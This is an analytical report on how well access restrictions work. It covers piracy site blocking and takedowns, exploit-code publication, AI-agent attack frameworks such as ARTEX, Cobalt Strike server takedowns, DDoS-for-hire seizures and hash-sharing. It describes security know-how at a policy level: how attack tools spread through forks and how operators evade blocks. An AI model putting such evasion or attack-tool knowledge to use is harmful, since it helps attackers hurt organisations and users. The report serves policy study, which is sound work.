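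Danaher and colleagues used the 2013 data to separate these explanations. If fear were the reason, users should have cut back on every sort of piracy, but visits fell at the unblocked cyberlockers and not at the unblocked torrent sites. Some of the blocked sites were popular link sites, which lead to cyberlockers and never to torrents. The films were still on the cyberlockers, but blocking the link sites made them harder to find. Danaher and colleagues concluded that the effort of searching and learning, rather than fear, had probably caused the drop.

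This argument depends on ruling out other explanations, but it may not rule out fear. Heavy users of the blocked sites were already turning to other torrent sites before the 2013 blocks began, perhaps because they had heard about the court case. Some of those other sites may also have been mirrors of blocked ones. Either could have hidden a fall in the use of these other sites caused by fear.

An experiment with search results supports the same conclusion more directly. In a 2019 study summarised by Danaher and colleagues, Sivan, Smith and Telang moved pirate links for films lower in the results, and legal viewing of those films rose significantly. Users received no warning or threat, so inconvenience is the obvious explanation.

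Fear seems to matter more when governments threaten the users themselves. France introduced a law that gave people caught sharing files two warnings, followed by penalties such as losing their internet access, and digital music sales rose by about 25 per cent. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to take pirates to court raised music sales by 36 per cent for six months, but then enforcement slackened and sales returned to normal. A review by Danaher and colleagues lists both results, along with a study that found no box-office gain in six countries with warning laws.

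### Megaupload and the loss of the files themselves

On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut down Megaupload, a file-hosting site that reportedly carried 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic. The department seized its servers, which held 25 million gigabytes of files, many of them pirated films. Links from other sites to those files stopped working.

Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, obtained weekly figures for digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries from three major studios. In the month before Megaupload was closed, nearly 17 per cent of Spanish internet users visited it or its streaming site, compared with under 2 per cent of Americans. If the closure led people to pay for films, sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular, and they did. Over the next 18 weeks, the studios' digital revenue was 6.5 to 8.5 per cent higher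 than Danaher and Smith estimated it would have been without the closure.

They also ran the analysis on the following winter, when there was no such closure, and found no similar rise, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Still, 12 countries is a small sample, and much of the basic correlation for sales came from four of them: France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico. The study came from the same Carnegie Mellon programme as the British one, and the studios that supplied the data had no control over the findings.

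Most of Megaupload's users probably did not start paying after it closed, even though revenue rose. By Danaher and Smith's figures, the two sites had about 24 million visitors a month in the 12 countries, while the closure led to at most about 66,000 extra purchases and rentals a week. That count covers only three studios' digital channels, but even several times as many would be a small share of the people who lost the site. Sales data can't show how many of the others found another source and how many went without.

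Cinemas may have lost money when Megaupload closed. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) compared films that had been on Megaupload with films that had not, using weekend takings for 308 films in 14 countries. On average, the films that had been on Megaupload did worse after it closed. Films that opened on very many screens gained, while those with the smallest releases lost.

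They attribute this to word of mouth. People who pirate a small film tell others about it, some of whom buy tickets. A blockbuster can rely on advertising instead.

The estimates are very imprecise. The average loss is about two-thirds of weekend revenue, which is hard to believe, and most versions of the calculation give results that are significant only at the 10 per cent level. Peukert and colleagues prefer the most cautious ends of their ranges: a gain of 47 per cent for the widest releases and a loss of 4 per cent for the narrowest, each compared with mid-sized releases. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, supported the study through a programme on digitisation and copyright.

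The box-office result is compatible with the rise in digital revenue. Danaher and Smith studied home viewing of films from three major studios, which could afford to advertise, while Peukert and colleagues studied cinema tickets and included many independent films. Still, the box-office result means that a successful takedown can hurt some of the people it is supposed to protect.

### kino.to and the loss of a list of links

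German police closed kino.to, the country's dominant site for pirated films and television, on 8 June 2011. Courts later sent six of its managers to prison. But kino.to was a link site, and fewer than 1 per cent of its 1.3 million links led to servers its owners controlled. It had offered about ten links for each film, and nearly all the linked files stayed online.

Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, tracked the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany throughout 2011. They compared them with 5,000 people in each of France, Italy and the UK, where almost nobody used the piracy site kino.to.

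Before the raid, kino.to received 79 per cent of German visits to pirate streaming sites. Its users' piracy fell by 27 per cent after the raid, compared with the roughly 79 per cent expected if they had not moved to other sites. The decline was steepest in the first five weeks, before users had settled on other sites. A new site, kinoX.to, opened about four weeks after the raid and immediately took a fifth of the market.

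Across the whole German sample, visits to pirate sites fell by 4.5 per cent compared with the other countries. The average fall was small partly because 83 per cent of the sample had never used kino.to. Aguiar and colleagues found no overall increase in visits to paid video services, cinema websites or Amazon's DVD pages.

About 43 per cent of kino.to's users had also visited another pirate site before the raid, and their visits to such sites increased more afterwards than other users' did. People who had used only kino.to visited cinema websites 2.6 per cent more often after it closed. This fits the idea that the effort of finding another pirate site deters some people from switching, although people who use several such sites may also be more skilled or more committed to piracy.

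The raid also made further enforcement harder. Within eight weeks, a group of 17 smaller sites, the second-largest site and kinoX.to each had about a third of the market. A second raid on a single site could therefore remove only about a third of the market, whereas the first had removed a site with 79 per cent of the visits. Aguiar and colleagues followed the market for six months, so they could not tell whether another dominant site emerged later.

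### What the news coverage did

Aguiar and colleagues could also see which news stories people opened. Among Germans who had never used kino.to, those who read about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 per cent more than those who didn't. The increase came mainly from people who read stories that named other pirate sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk.

Of the articles that people in the sample read, 46 per cent mentioned alternatives to kino.to, and one headline said that a successor was already online. Only 11 per cent reported that viewers might face prosecution. People who read those articles seemed to pirate less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

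The 35 per cent figure comes from just 100 people, and they chose what to read. Someone who had recently become interested in free films might have searched for kino.to, learned from an article that it had closed and gone to one of its rivals. The article would then have made a pirate site easier to find, which is still a problem for the police, but it would not have prompted the reader's interest in piracy.

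People who had never used kino.to, including both readers and non-readers, increased their visits to pirate sites by only 0.8 per cent, so the publicity did not cancel out the fall among former users.

News of a shutdown can also make people more aware of the law. Peukert and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of Germans who thought it legal to watch films through link sites fell from 24 per cent in 2010 to 12 per cent in 2012. Both kino.to and Megaupload closed during that period, amid heavy press coverage. The surveys don't show whether the people who changed their minds used such sites less.

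### Source copies and access channels

The studies suggest that removing source copies, or many access channels at once, does more than closing one channel. Megaupload's closure removed files and raised digital revenue, while the closure of kino.to removed only a list of links and did not raise legal viewing. The British block on The Pirate Bay also did not raise legal viewing, and a Dutch block on the same site brought no lasting fall in piracy, according to the review by Danaher and colleagues.

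Their review also includes a study by Imke Reimers of pirated e-books. A private company looked for illegal copies of particular titles, got websites to take them down and had search engines drop the links. Sales of those titles rose by 15 per cent, one of the largest effects of any measure aimed at supply. The company targeted the copies and the search links together, so the result can't show which mattered more.

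Source copies should be harder to replace than link sites. A new link site can list the same files as the old one, as kinoX.to's quick arrival suggests, but replacing a cyberlocker means uploading the films again and paying to store them.

But the contrast between Megaupload and kino.to is not clear-cut. Megaupload did not have the only copies. On one comparable link site, the typical film had 48 alternative links, according to earlier research cited by Aguiar and colleagues. The closure also frightened other cyberlockers. Fileserve, a popular competitor, stopped letting people download files they had not uploaded themselves, which made it useless for sharing films. Some of the revenue gain may therefore have come from rivals protecting themselves. The RealDVD ruling similarly made other makers of DVD-copying products cautious.

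The studies also measured different outcomes. Danaher and Smith measured sales rather than piracy, while Aguiar and colleagues measured visits to websites. And German viewers in 2011 had fewer good legal services than British viewers in 2014. The pattern is plausible and fits every case, but there are only a handful of cases.

### Faster blocking in Southeast Asia

Pirate sites can now change addresses within hours, and some governments have responded by blocking them faster. In *When Does Website Blocking Actually Work?*, Herps, Watters and colleagues (2025) compared four countries between April 2020 and April 2022. In Indonesia and Vietnam, officials could block a site without a court order. Malaysia combined legal review with administrative action, and Singapore required a court order.

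| Country | Time to carry out a block | Sites blocked | Fall in visits to blocked sites | Fall in all piracy traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | Under 24 hours | 520 | 72% | 58.8% |
| Malaysia | 2 to 4 days | 410 | 60% | 53.6% |
| Vietnam | 2 to 5 days | 380 | 55% | 49.6% |
| Singapore | Several months | 243 | 38% | 9.5% |

Traffic to legal streaming services rose by 15 per cent in Indonesia and 8 per cent in Malaysia, and hardly changed in the other two countries. Herps and colleagues attribute Indonesia's results to quick action and to officials who kept looking for new addresses. In Singapore, some blocked sites regained their traffic within weeks.

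These reported falls in piracy are much larger than any found in Europe, but Herps and colleagues don't give the comparison needed to attribute them to blocking. Their controls were Thailand and the Philippines, which had no systematic blocking, but they report only the average levels of piracy there, not how those levels changed. Lockdowns had disrupted everyone's viewing habits, so piracy may have fallen in those countries too.

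Average piracy levels weren't consistently lower in countries with more blocking either. Pirate sites' share of web traffic in Indonesia was about a fifth of their share in Thailand, but that gap could have existed before the blocks. Malaysia blocked 410 sites, yet pirate sites still had a slightly larger share of traffic there than in the Philippines.

The Premier League, which sells the rights to English football, paid the lead author a salary during the study, and an anti-piracy coalition supplied the blocking records. The results agree with the British finding that broad blocking works better than narrow blocking, but are weak evidence for it. They also can't separate the effect of blocking sites quickly from the effect of blocking many sites, because the country that blocked fastest also blocked the most.

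### Overblocking in Italy

Italy went further in February 2024, when it began letting rights holders report illegal football streams through a government platform called Piracy Shield. Internet providers then have 30 minutes to block whatever is reported, and neither they nor the regulator checks the report first. In 2025 the regulator extended the system to live films and television series.

A report can give a website's domain name or its IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. Blocking an IP address is risky because hundreds of unrelated websites may share it. Hosting companies also reuse addresses, so an innocent customer may receive one that a pirate has abandoned.

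Both the domain and the IP blocks have cut off legitimate services. In February 2024 the platform blocked an IP address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, making more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October a rights holder reported a Google domain, and the resulting block cut Italians off from Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

*90th Minute*, a 2025 conference paper by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, investigated how common such mistakes were. The regulator does not publish what it blocks, so the researchers used a leaked list. They checked it against public lookup tools and confirmed 10,918 IP addresses and more than 42,000 domain names. They then searched for other websites that depended on those addresses and inspected the ones that still responded.

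Sommese and colleagues found 510 websites unrelated to streaming that the platform was still blocking, wholly or partly, and another 665 that it had affected earlier. IP blocks caused 508 of the 510 current cases. The affected sites included hotels, a car mechanic and a nunnery, and domains stayed affected for about 320 days on average. A Portuguese hosting company lost email contact with its Italian customers and asked for a new IP address without knowing why the old one had failed. The true number of affected sites is probably higher, since the researchers could not see every website and many of those they found no longer responded.

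Of 6,630 blocked domains with historical records, 4,039 later pointed to at least one IP address that was not on the block list. Viewers could still reach these sites if their connection did not enforce the separate block on the domain name. The data show that operators tried to escape the blocks or could have escaped them. Sommese and colleagues did not measure viewing, so their data do not show whether Italians watched fewer illegal matches.

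Anthropic's takedown notice over Claude Code also affected lawful material, but the company corrected the notice within hours. By contrast, the owner of a small website outside Italy may never learn that Italy has blocked the site.

*The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026), an assessment for the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that rights holders ask for too much blocking because they bear none of the cost. It recommends making them help pay for blocking and accept liability for the damage it causes. It also recommends ending IP blocking and using more precise methods where blocking is necessary. More precise methods would spare most of the sites wrongly blocked in Italy, but they would not stop pirates from registering new domains.

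### What the paid alternatives contribute

Most of the measured gains came from people who switched to a paid service, so the gains depended on what those services offered. When kino.to closed in 2011, Netflix was still three years from launching in Germany, and the paid services of the time had smaller catalogues. British viewers who lost access to 53 sites in 2014 could subscribe to Netflix and find much of what they wanted.

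Removing a legal source can increase piracy. Aguiar and colleagues describe a US study of programmes withdrawn from Apple's iTunes store. Piracy of those programmes increased, but DVD sales did not. In the Netherlands, the share of people who pirated music fell from 35 to 23 per cent between 2008 and 2012, while the share who pirated video rose from 11 to 18 per cent. The researchers who collected these figures attributed the difference to how people saw the price and availability of the legal versions.

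Marcus and colleagues make a similar argument about the European Union, where visits to sites with pirated films fell from 2.6 per internet user per month in January 2017 to 0.9 at the end of 2023. They attribute the fall to lower prices and wider choice. In a 2023 survey of more than 25,000 people, 43 per cent of those who used illegal sources said lower prices might make them stop. This agrees with the other evidence, though people may give that answer because it sounds better than admitting they want films for free.

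Marcus and colleagues describe the effects of blocking as limited and short-lived. They have stronger evidence for "limited" than for "short-lived". They cite a 2023 study by Danaher and others in which legal viewing rose by 8.1 and 3.1 per cent after two waves of blocking in India, and by 5.2 per cent after one in Brazil, with no consistent sign that users had moved to other pirate sites. But they acknowledge that nobody has reliable estimates of how long such effects last. The British study stopped after three months and the Megaupload study after 18 weeks, so the gains might have faded soon afterwards or lasted for years.

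As the cost model predicts, a small obstacle reduces piracy more when people can easily switch to a paid service. If there is no paid version, viewers have to either search for a pirated copy or miss the film.

Many people who misuse an AI model have no lawful substitute for it. Someone who uses a voice cloner to make an audiobook can pay a commercial service instead, but that service may refuse a fraudster. The gains in the piracy studies came largely from people who, like the audiobook maker, had a legal alternative. The studies provide much less evidence about what people do after losing a tool that no lawful company will replace.

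## Does restricting exploit code and hacking tools hold back attackers?

Making hacking tools harder to get is less likely to deter people than doing the same with pirated films, because criminals who lose a tool have no lawful service to turn to. Attacks tend to start earlier and spread further when code for them is public, though that does not show what removing the code would achieve. Companies and police seem to have done better by going after the servers that a tool needs, but the best-measured gain, against websites that sell attacks, lasted about six weeks.

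### Should researchers publish exploit code?

Exploit code is a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Researchers who find a flaw often write exploit code to prove the flaw is real, then have to decide whether to publish the code. The software's maker may already have issued a patch, an update that fixes the flaw, but many organisations take weeks or months to install patches.

People who favour publishing argue that some attackers already have working code, so defenders should have it too. A company can use it to imitate an attack on its own systems and check that the patch works. Publication can also pressure software makers. Some refuse to fix a flaw or tell their customers about it, according to Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), a press release from a firm that helps companies decide what to patch first. Researchers may then publish the flaw to warn everyone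 else. Google usually gives a maker 90 days before publishing the details.

The argument against publishing exploit code is that it most helps people who could not have written it. A government spy agency can write its own, but a less skilled criminal may need someone else's. Withholding the code therefore deters only attackers who lack the skill to write it or would not take the time.

### GitHub and the Exchange flaws

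In March 2021 Microsoft issued emergency patches for four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Hafnium, a state-backed Chinese group, had been using them since January. At least ten advanced hacking groups eventually used them, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, and attackers infected as many as 100,000 servers.

A week after the patches came out, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted exploit code for the flaws on GitHub. Jang had deliberately left errors in the code, so anyone had to fix it before using it, according to Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, soon removed the code because attackers were exploiting the flaws.

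CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* describes the argument that followed. Nguyen said that publication would prompt organisations to patch, and Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, agreed that working code can give them the incentive they need. Others replied that small organisations often can't patch quickly, even with that incentive. Some researchers also accused GitHub of a double standard, because it had previously allowed exploit code for other companies' products.

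In *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, the security company Tenable later objected that the removal had stopped defenders from studying the code while attacks continued. But the code was still on other sites, including GitLab, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021). If attackers could easily find it there, most defenders could too, so the removal probably delayed both by a few minutes.

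Those few minutes would probably have stopped few people. The most capable groups already had their own exploits, and complete beginners could not have repaired Nguyen's. That leaves only people who could fix broken code but would not look for it on a second website.

GitHub proposed new rules the following month, and security researchers criticised the draft. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), published in June, explicitly allows "dual-use" material, which both defenders and attackers can use. GitHub assumes people who post it mean well and lets them appeal if it restricts their work.

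GitHub's current rule lets it step in when abuse is very widespread and an ongoing attack is using the site itself to deliver the code. It then usually puts the code behind a login, and deletes it only as a last resort. GitHub keeps the restrictions temporary where possible and does not try to remove every copy. It therefore does much less to contain a dangerous program than to enforce a copyright claim, which can take down thousands of forks at once.

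### Does public code lead to more attacks?

In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for only 3,164 of them, or about 4 per cent. Half of those exploits appeared within two days, but a minority took much longer, which raised the average delay to 91 days. To keep such code from spreading, a host would usually have to act very quickly.

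A 2020 study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, a research company, examined 473 software flaws from 2019 that attackers had used. It found that attackers gained an average head start of 47 days when exploit code became public before a patch.

A larger study, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), used data from nearly 500 organisations on flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Exploitation began an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. Despite the early warning, organisations took longer to fix these flaws, an average of 63 days compared with 53 days for others.

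The 2021 study also found public exploit code for 6.5 per cent of flaws and signs of exploitation for 3.7 per cent; 1.3 per cent had both. Attackers had therefore used a fifth of the flaws with public code, but less than 3 per cent of the rest. But about two-thirds of the flaws they used had no public code, so withholding every published exploit would not have prevented those attacks.

Among flaws that attackers used, however, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as those without, spread over six times as many organisations. If 15 times is the average per flaw, flaws with public code accounted for almost 90 per cent of the activity. That is roughly what one would expect if determined attackers write their own exploits and many more people use whatever is available.

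But the 15-fold difference probably overstates the effect of publication. Researchers and attackers are both more likely to write exploits for widely used software. Sometimes the attacks come first and prompt the research, as they did with Exchange. A fair test would compare similar flaws that differed only in whether somebody had published code, and neither study did that.

Kenna Security raised another objection to its own results, that publishing code might make attacks easier to detect without making them more common. Published code helps security companies write signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise an attack. The 2021 study weakens this explanation for the 98-day gap, because signatures arrived later when code had come out before the patch. Better detection could still explain part of the 15-fold difference between flaws with public code and flaws without it.

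The studies also provide more evidence about the decision to publish than about removal afterwards. A researcher who waits for a patch before publishing may deny attackers a few months' use of the code, but a host that deletes the code two days after its release can't recover the copies people have already made.

Delaying the release of exploit code helps more when organisations patch quickly. Organisations in the 2021 study fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and products from the business software maker SAP. An extra month without public exploit code could protect most users of Google and Microsoft products, but would make little difference to an organisation that leaves a flaw open for years.

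### What AI does to the value of withholding code

A patch shows skilled attackers what was wrong with the software, so they can work backwards from it to an exploit. This has traditionally taken an expert days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026), which sets out tests of whether AI agents can do the same job. If they can, keeping a researcher's exploit private will matter less. The software maker can't withhold the patch, because users need it.

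Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks, according to *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026). The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI models and ordinary security scanners the published descriptions of a small set of known flaws. One leading model exploited a substantial share of them, while the others failed. In such a case, even a short public warning can give attackers some of the help they used to get from exploit code.

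*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports figures from the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset of 3,549 flaws and the exploits for them. The median time from disclosure to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero (the day of disclosure) in 2025 and 2026. *Certifying Ghosts* acknowledges that the data do not prove AI caused the fall.

Attackers may well have become much faster, but it is also doubtful that the delay fell by as much as two years. Householder and colleagues, whose data come mostly from before 2018, found a median delay of only two days. The Zero Day Clock combines ten sources that date exploits in different ways. And if each year's figure covers flaws disclosed in that year, late exploits for 2018 flaws have had eight years to appear, while those for 2026 flaws have had only months.

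Cheaper exploits also don't necessarily lead to a matching rise in successful attacks. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that attackers exploited a software flaw in 20 per cent of breaches, used stolen login details in 22 per cent and deceived someone with a fake message in 16 per cent. The security company Mandiant, which has a different set of clients, put the share for software flaws at 33 per cent. Many of these flaws were old ones that the victims hadn't patched, so attackers did not always need new ones.

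Withholding a single exploit therefore probably delays attackers less than it did when Kenna Security and Cyentia collected their data. It would be more valuable to withhold a program that directs AI agents to find and attack weaknesses, since such a program can replace many separate exploits and much of the skill needed to use them. In the autumn of 2026, the owners of two such programs tried to take them back.

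### ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in August 2026. The tool connects to a language model the user chooses and sets up a team of AI agents to break into computer systems. Companies can use such tools for penetration testing, in which they ask someone to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals and state-backed groups soon used ARTEX against banks, governments and health organisations.

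On 8 October ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, published a statement about the abuse and withdrew the code. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes Autumn-27's complaint that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". Autumn-27 promised to stop updating ARTEX and make it closed source, but others were still offering it to anyone who wanted it.

The FBI warned in November that the hacking tool ARTEX was spreading through forks, translated versions, archived copies and a commercial edition. The FBI said the tool let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that some intrusions had gained privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

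Users of ARTEX control it through a web page, which many leave visible to the whole internet. Researchers counted 8,427 of these pages between 1 June and 24 November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after Autumn-27 removed the original code, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Fewer than 10 new pages appeared each week in August, compared with between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. Someone posted an English translation to GitHub on the day of the removal, and by late November it had more than 6,900 forks.

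The count doesn't establish The Hacker News's conclusion that the withdrawal increased the use of ARTEX. Subtracting the later pages leaves 831 from before the withdrawal. Hardly any of those dated from August, so most must have appeared in the five or six weeks before 8 October, when use was already climbing steeply. News of the attacks also kept publicizing the tool, and nobody knows how many people would have installed it if the original had stayed up.

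The totals count a control page twice if it moves to another server, and they include many pages that belonged to security researchers and professional testers. Still, they show that withdrawing the original did not make ARTEX hard to get. The translation probably made it easier for English speakers.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, reported similar findings in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). On 23 November it detected about 4,200 visible installations of AI attack tools. ARTEX made up around 70 per cent of detected installations on most days that week. AntiFox, a fork of ARTEX, grew from a handful of installations to about 200.

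CyberStrikeAI was the other withdrawn tool. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September and announced in November that it had permanently removed the public version because criminals were using it. The project had more than 1,300 forks by then, and independent forks are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). ThreatBook advised people to question whether other forks were safe, a reasonable warning that may also put off some cautious users. It is too early to say whether fewer people are using the tool.

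Both owners acted within months of discovering the abuse, but by then they controlled only the official copy. In many cases, ARTEX still depends on a language model outside the user's computer to run its agents. The FBI found that most attackers used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's. A company that sells access to a model can close an account it catches running ARTEX, whichever fork the customer has. But attackers can switch providers or run an open-weight model themselves, and Amazon has found groups stealing other people's AI accounts to pay for their attacks.

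### Cutting off cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial program from 2012, helps security teams imitate attackers. Criminals obtained older versions, removed the licence checks and used these "cracked" copies in ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, could not delete the copies. It worked with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a health-sector security group, to target the servers that criminals ran them on.

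A copy of a hacking tool does no harm until a criminal uses it, which requires a server that stays online to send instructions to the infected computers. Another company usually owns that server, or the network it is on, and can switch it off without the criminal's cooperation. The criminal then loses contact with the infected computers but still has the tool.

In March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed the three organisations to act against this infrastructure, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. They could notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take the servers offline. In July 2024 police forces from several countries joined the effort through Operation Morpheus. They reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, who took down 593 of them, or 86 per cent.

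Fortra announced in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent over two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 domain names. On average, they shut down servers in the United States within a week of detection, and servers worldwide within two weeks.

An 80 per cent fall would be remarkable, since criminals have strong reasons to continue, but the figure comes from Fortra, which owns the tool and has a commercial interest in showing that the abuse is under control. Its announcement gives neither the underlying numbers nor the method of counting. The figure also covers only the copies that Fortra and its partners could see, so a criminal who hides a server better drops out of the count while still using the tool.

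The larger uncertainty is whether criminals switched to other tools. Microsoft had already warned in 2022 that attackers were adopting Sliver, a free tool with similar uses. Neither Fortra nor The Record reports how many former Cobalt Strike users switched, or whether ransomware attacks fell along with the number of cracked copies. The campaign may have made Cobalt Strike much less convenient for criminals but done little to reduce the total number of attacks.

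Restricting exploit code and hacking tools also depends on hosting companies responding to complaints. Some specialise in ignoring them, a practice known as bulletproof hosting. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes how pressure on the largest bulletproof providers has broken up the market and let newcomers in, while criminals still want the service.

Server takedowns may also become too slow. Closing a server in a week can interrupt a long ransomware operation, but an AI tool can sometimes gain privileged access in less than three hours. A takedown would then often come too late for the current victim, though it could still protect the next one.

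### Closing websites that sell attacks

Police have dealt with DDoS-for-hire services for longer, and researchers have measured the results much better. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or internet connection with unwanted traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, often for around $20 a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or disconnect an opponent from a game, and many of them wrongly believe it is legal.

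On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. For *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues redirected visitors from the seized addresses to a warning page and recorded 1.8 million ordinary visits. They also monitored the services' chat channels and used four separate sources to estimate the number of attacks.

Twenty-three of the 48 booters never returned. The other 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. But the replacement sites got 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, even though most had nearly identical names and the owners announced the new addresses on Telegram.

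The number of attacks fell as well:

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall allowing for trend and season |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopscotch (academic sensors) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot (academic sensors) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout (a network security company) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own claims | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

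The first three rows cover the main type of attack that booters sell. The last column converts the coefficients in Vu and colleagues' statistical model into percentages. These estimates are rough, and the plausible range for Hopscotch, for example, is 3 to 62 per cent. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit.

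All four sources show that the decline was brief. Attacks recovered after about six weeks, and the Hopscotch count rose above its earlier level. Police closures in December 2018 had produced a dip of similar length.

Attacks could recover despite the loss of visitors. New booters opened and may have taken many of the old customers, and two large services that together claimed more than half of all attacks survived. The people who gave up may also have launched few attacks in the first place. Some customers were far more active than others. One account was still sending hundreds of attack requests a day to a seized service months after the police had closed it, probably because the account was reselling attacks automatically.

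In May 2023 the FBI seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which it had already closed in December. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and the seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks. Visits to the sites that had come back after December fell by 70 per cent but recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first seizures had driven out the less committed operators and users. Those who remained were better prepared, and the repeat offenders typically had a new address working within an hour of registering it.

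Most customers seem to have had little technical skill. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or VPN that would disguise the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. But a quarter of the visiting addresses appeared at more than one seized site, so even unskilled customers often knew of other sites to try.

### Warning the customers

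The UK's National Crime Agency also tried to reach these customers directly. From December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds. A 2019 study by Ben Collier and others, which Vu and colleagues summarise, found that attacks on British targets stayed flat for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

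Around the December 2022 seizures, the agency set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but people soon lost interest. The combined effect of several years of enforcement may have brought more lasting change. On Hack Forums, a site popular with low-level hackers, users no longer commonly described booters as legal, and more of them mentioned the risk of arrest. Booters have also nearly vanished from search results after requests by the agency.

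Advertisements and fake sites make the tools seem riskier to customers but no harder to use. This approach seems well suited to teenagers who think they are playing a prank, but much less so to people who sell attacks for a living. NightmareStresser lost a domain in the 2022 seizures but was still operating when the US Justice Department seized it in September 2026. It had more than 550,000 users, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026).

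The remaining attackers appear to be more capable. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that law enforcement has helped to reduce the number of DDoS attacks, while hijacked cloud servers and very large botnets (networks of infected devices under one person's control) have made them more intense. Vu and colleagues would count it as a success to turn DDoS attacks from a mass-market crime into a problem of skilled individuals, but victims large enough to attract those individuals may not see it that way.

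### Mirai after its source code became public

Botnets are hard to suppress partly because anyone can build on the code of old ones. According to Trend Micro, malware authors regularly take material from GitHub, published exploits and leaked source code. The best-known example is Mirai, which infected poorly protected cameras and home routers and used them for DDoS attacks. One of its creators posted the source code on Hack Forums in the autumn of 2016.

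Other people quickly made their own versions of Mirai. In November 2016, one of these variants disrupted the internet connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany. The FBI identified Mirai's three original creators, who pleaded guilty in 2017, but by then the variants no longer depended on them. Each new operator could run separate control servers, so shutting down one botnet left the others working.

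Investigators can still take down Mirai servers one at a time, as Fortra and Microsoft did with Cobalt Strike. But Mirai has no owner who can improve its protections or ask a court to act against unlicensed copies. Both programs were still in circulation nearly ten years after Mirai's code came out. In June 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that they were running at the same hosting company (Antipov, *Cobalt Strike, Mirai, инфостилеры под одной крышей*, 2026).

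## How well does sharing fingerprints of banned files between platforms work?

Checking uploads against a shared list of fingerprints stops most unchanged copies of a banned image or video, but it works less well on edited copies and only on platforms that do the checking. In the best-documented case, Facebook found about 1.5 million copies of one video in a day and blocked roughly four in five before anyone could see them. A site that hosts AI models could detect exact copies of a banned model in the same way. Detecting modified versions requires a different kind of fingerprint, which researchers have tried only on a small scale.

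With a shared list, one decision about an image can apply to every later upload of it on every participating platform. A takedown notice, by contrast, covers only particular files, and police who close one server must then look for the next.

### From upload to match

When someone uploads a photo, the platform computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with a shared list of hashes of banned material. If it finds a match, it can block the photo, send it to a moderator or report the user. The platform doesn't need to hold the banned images, because the list contains only hashes, and it is extremely difficult to turn a hash back into a picture. When one company finds a new banned image, it can add the hash to the list so that other companies can block the image without having seen it.

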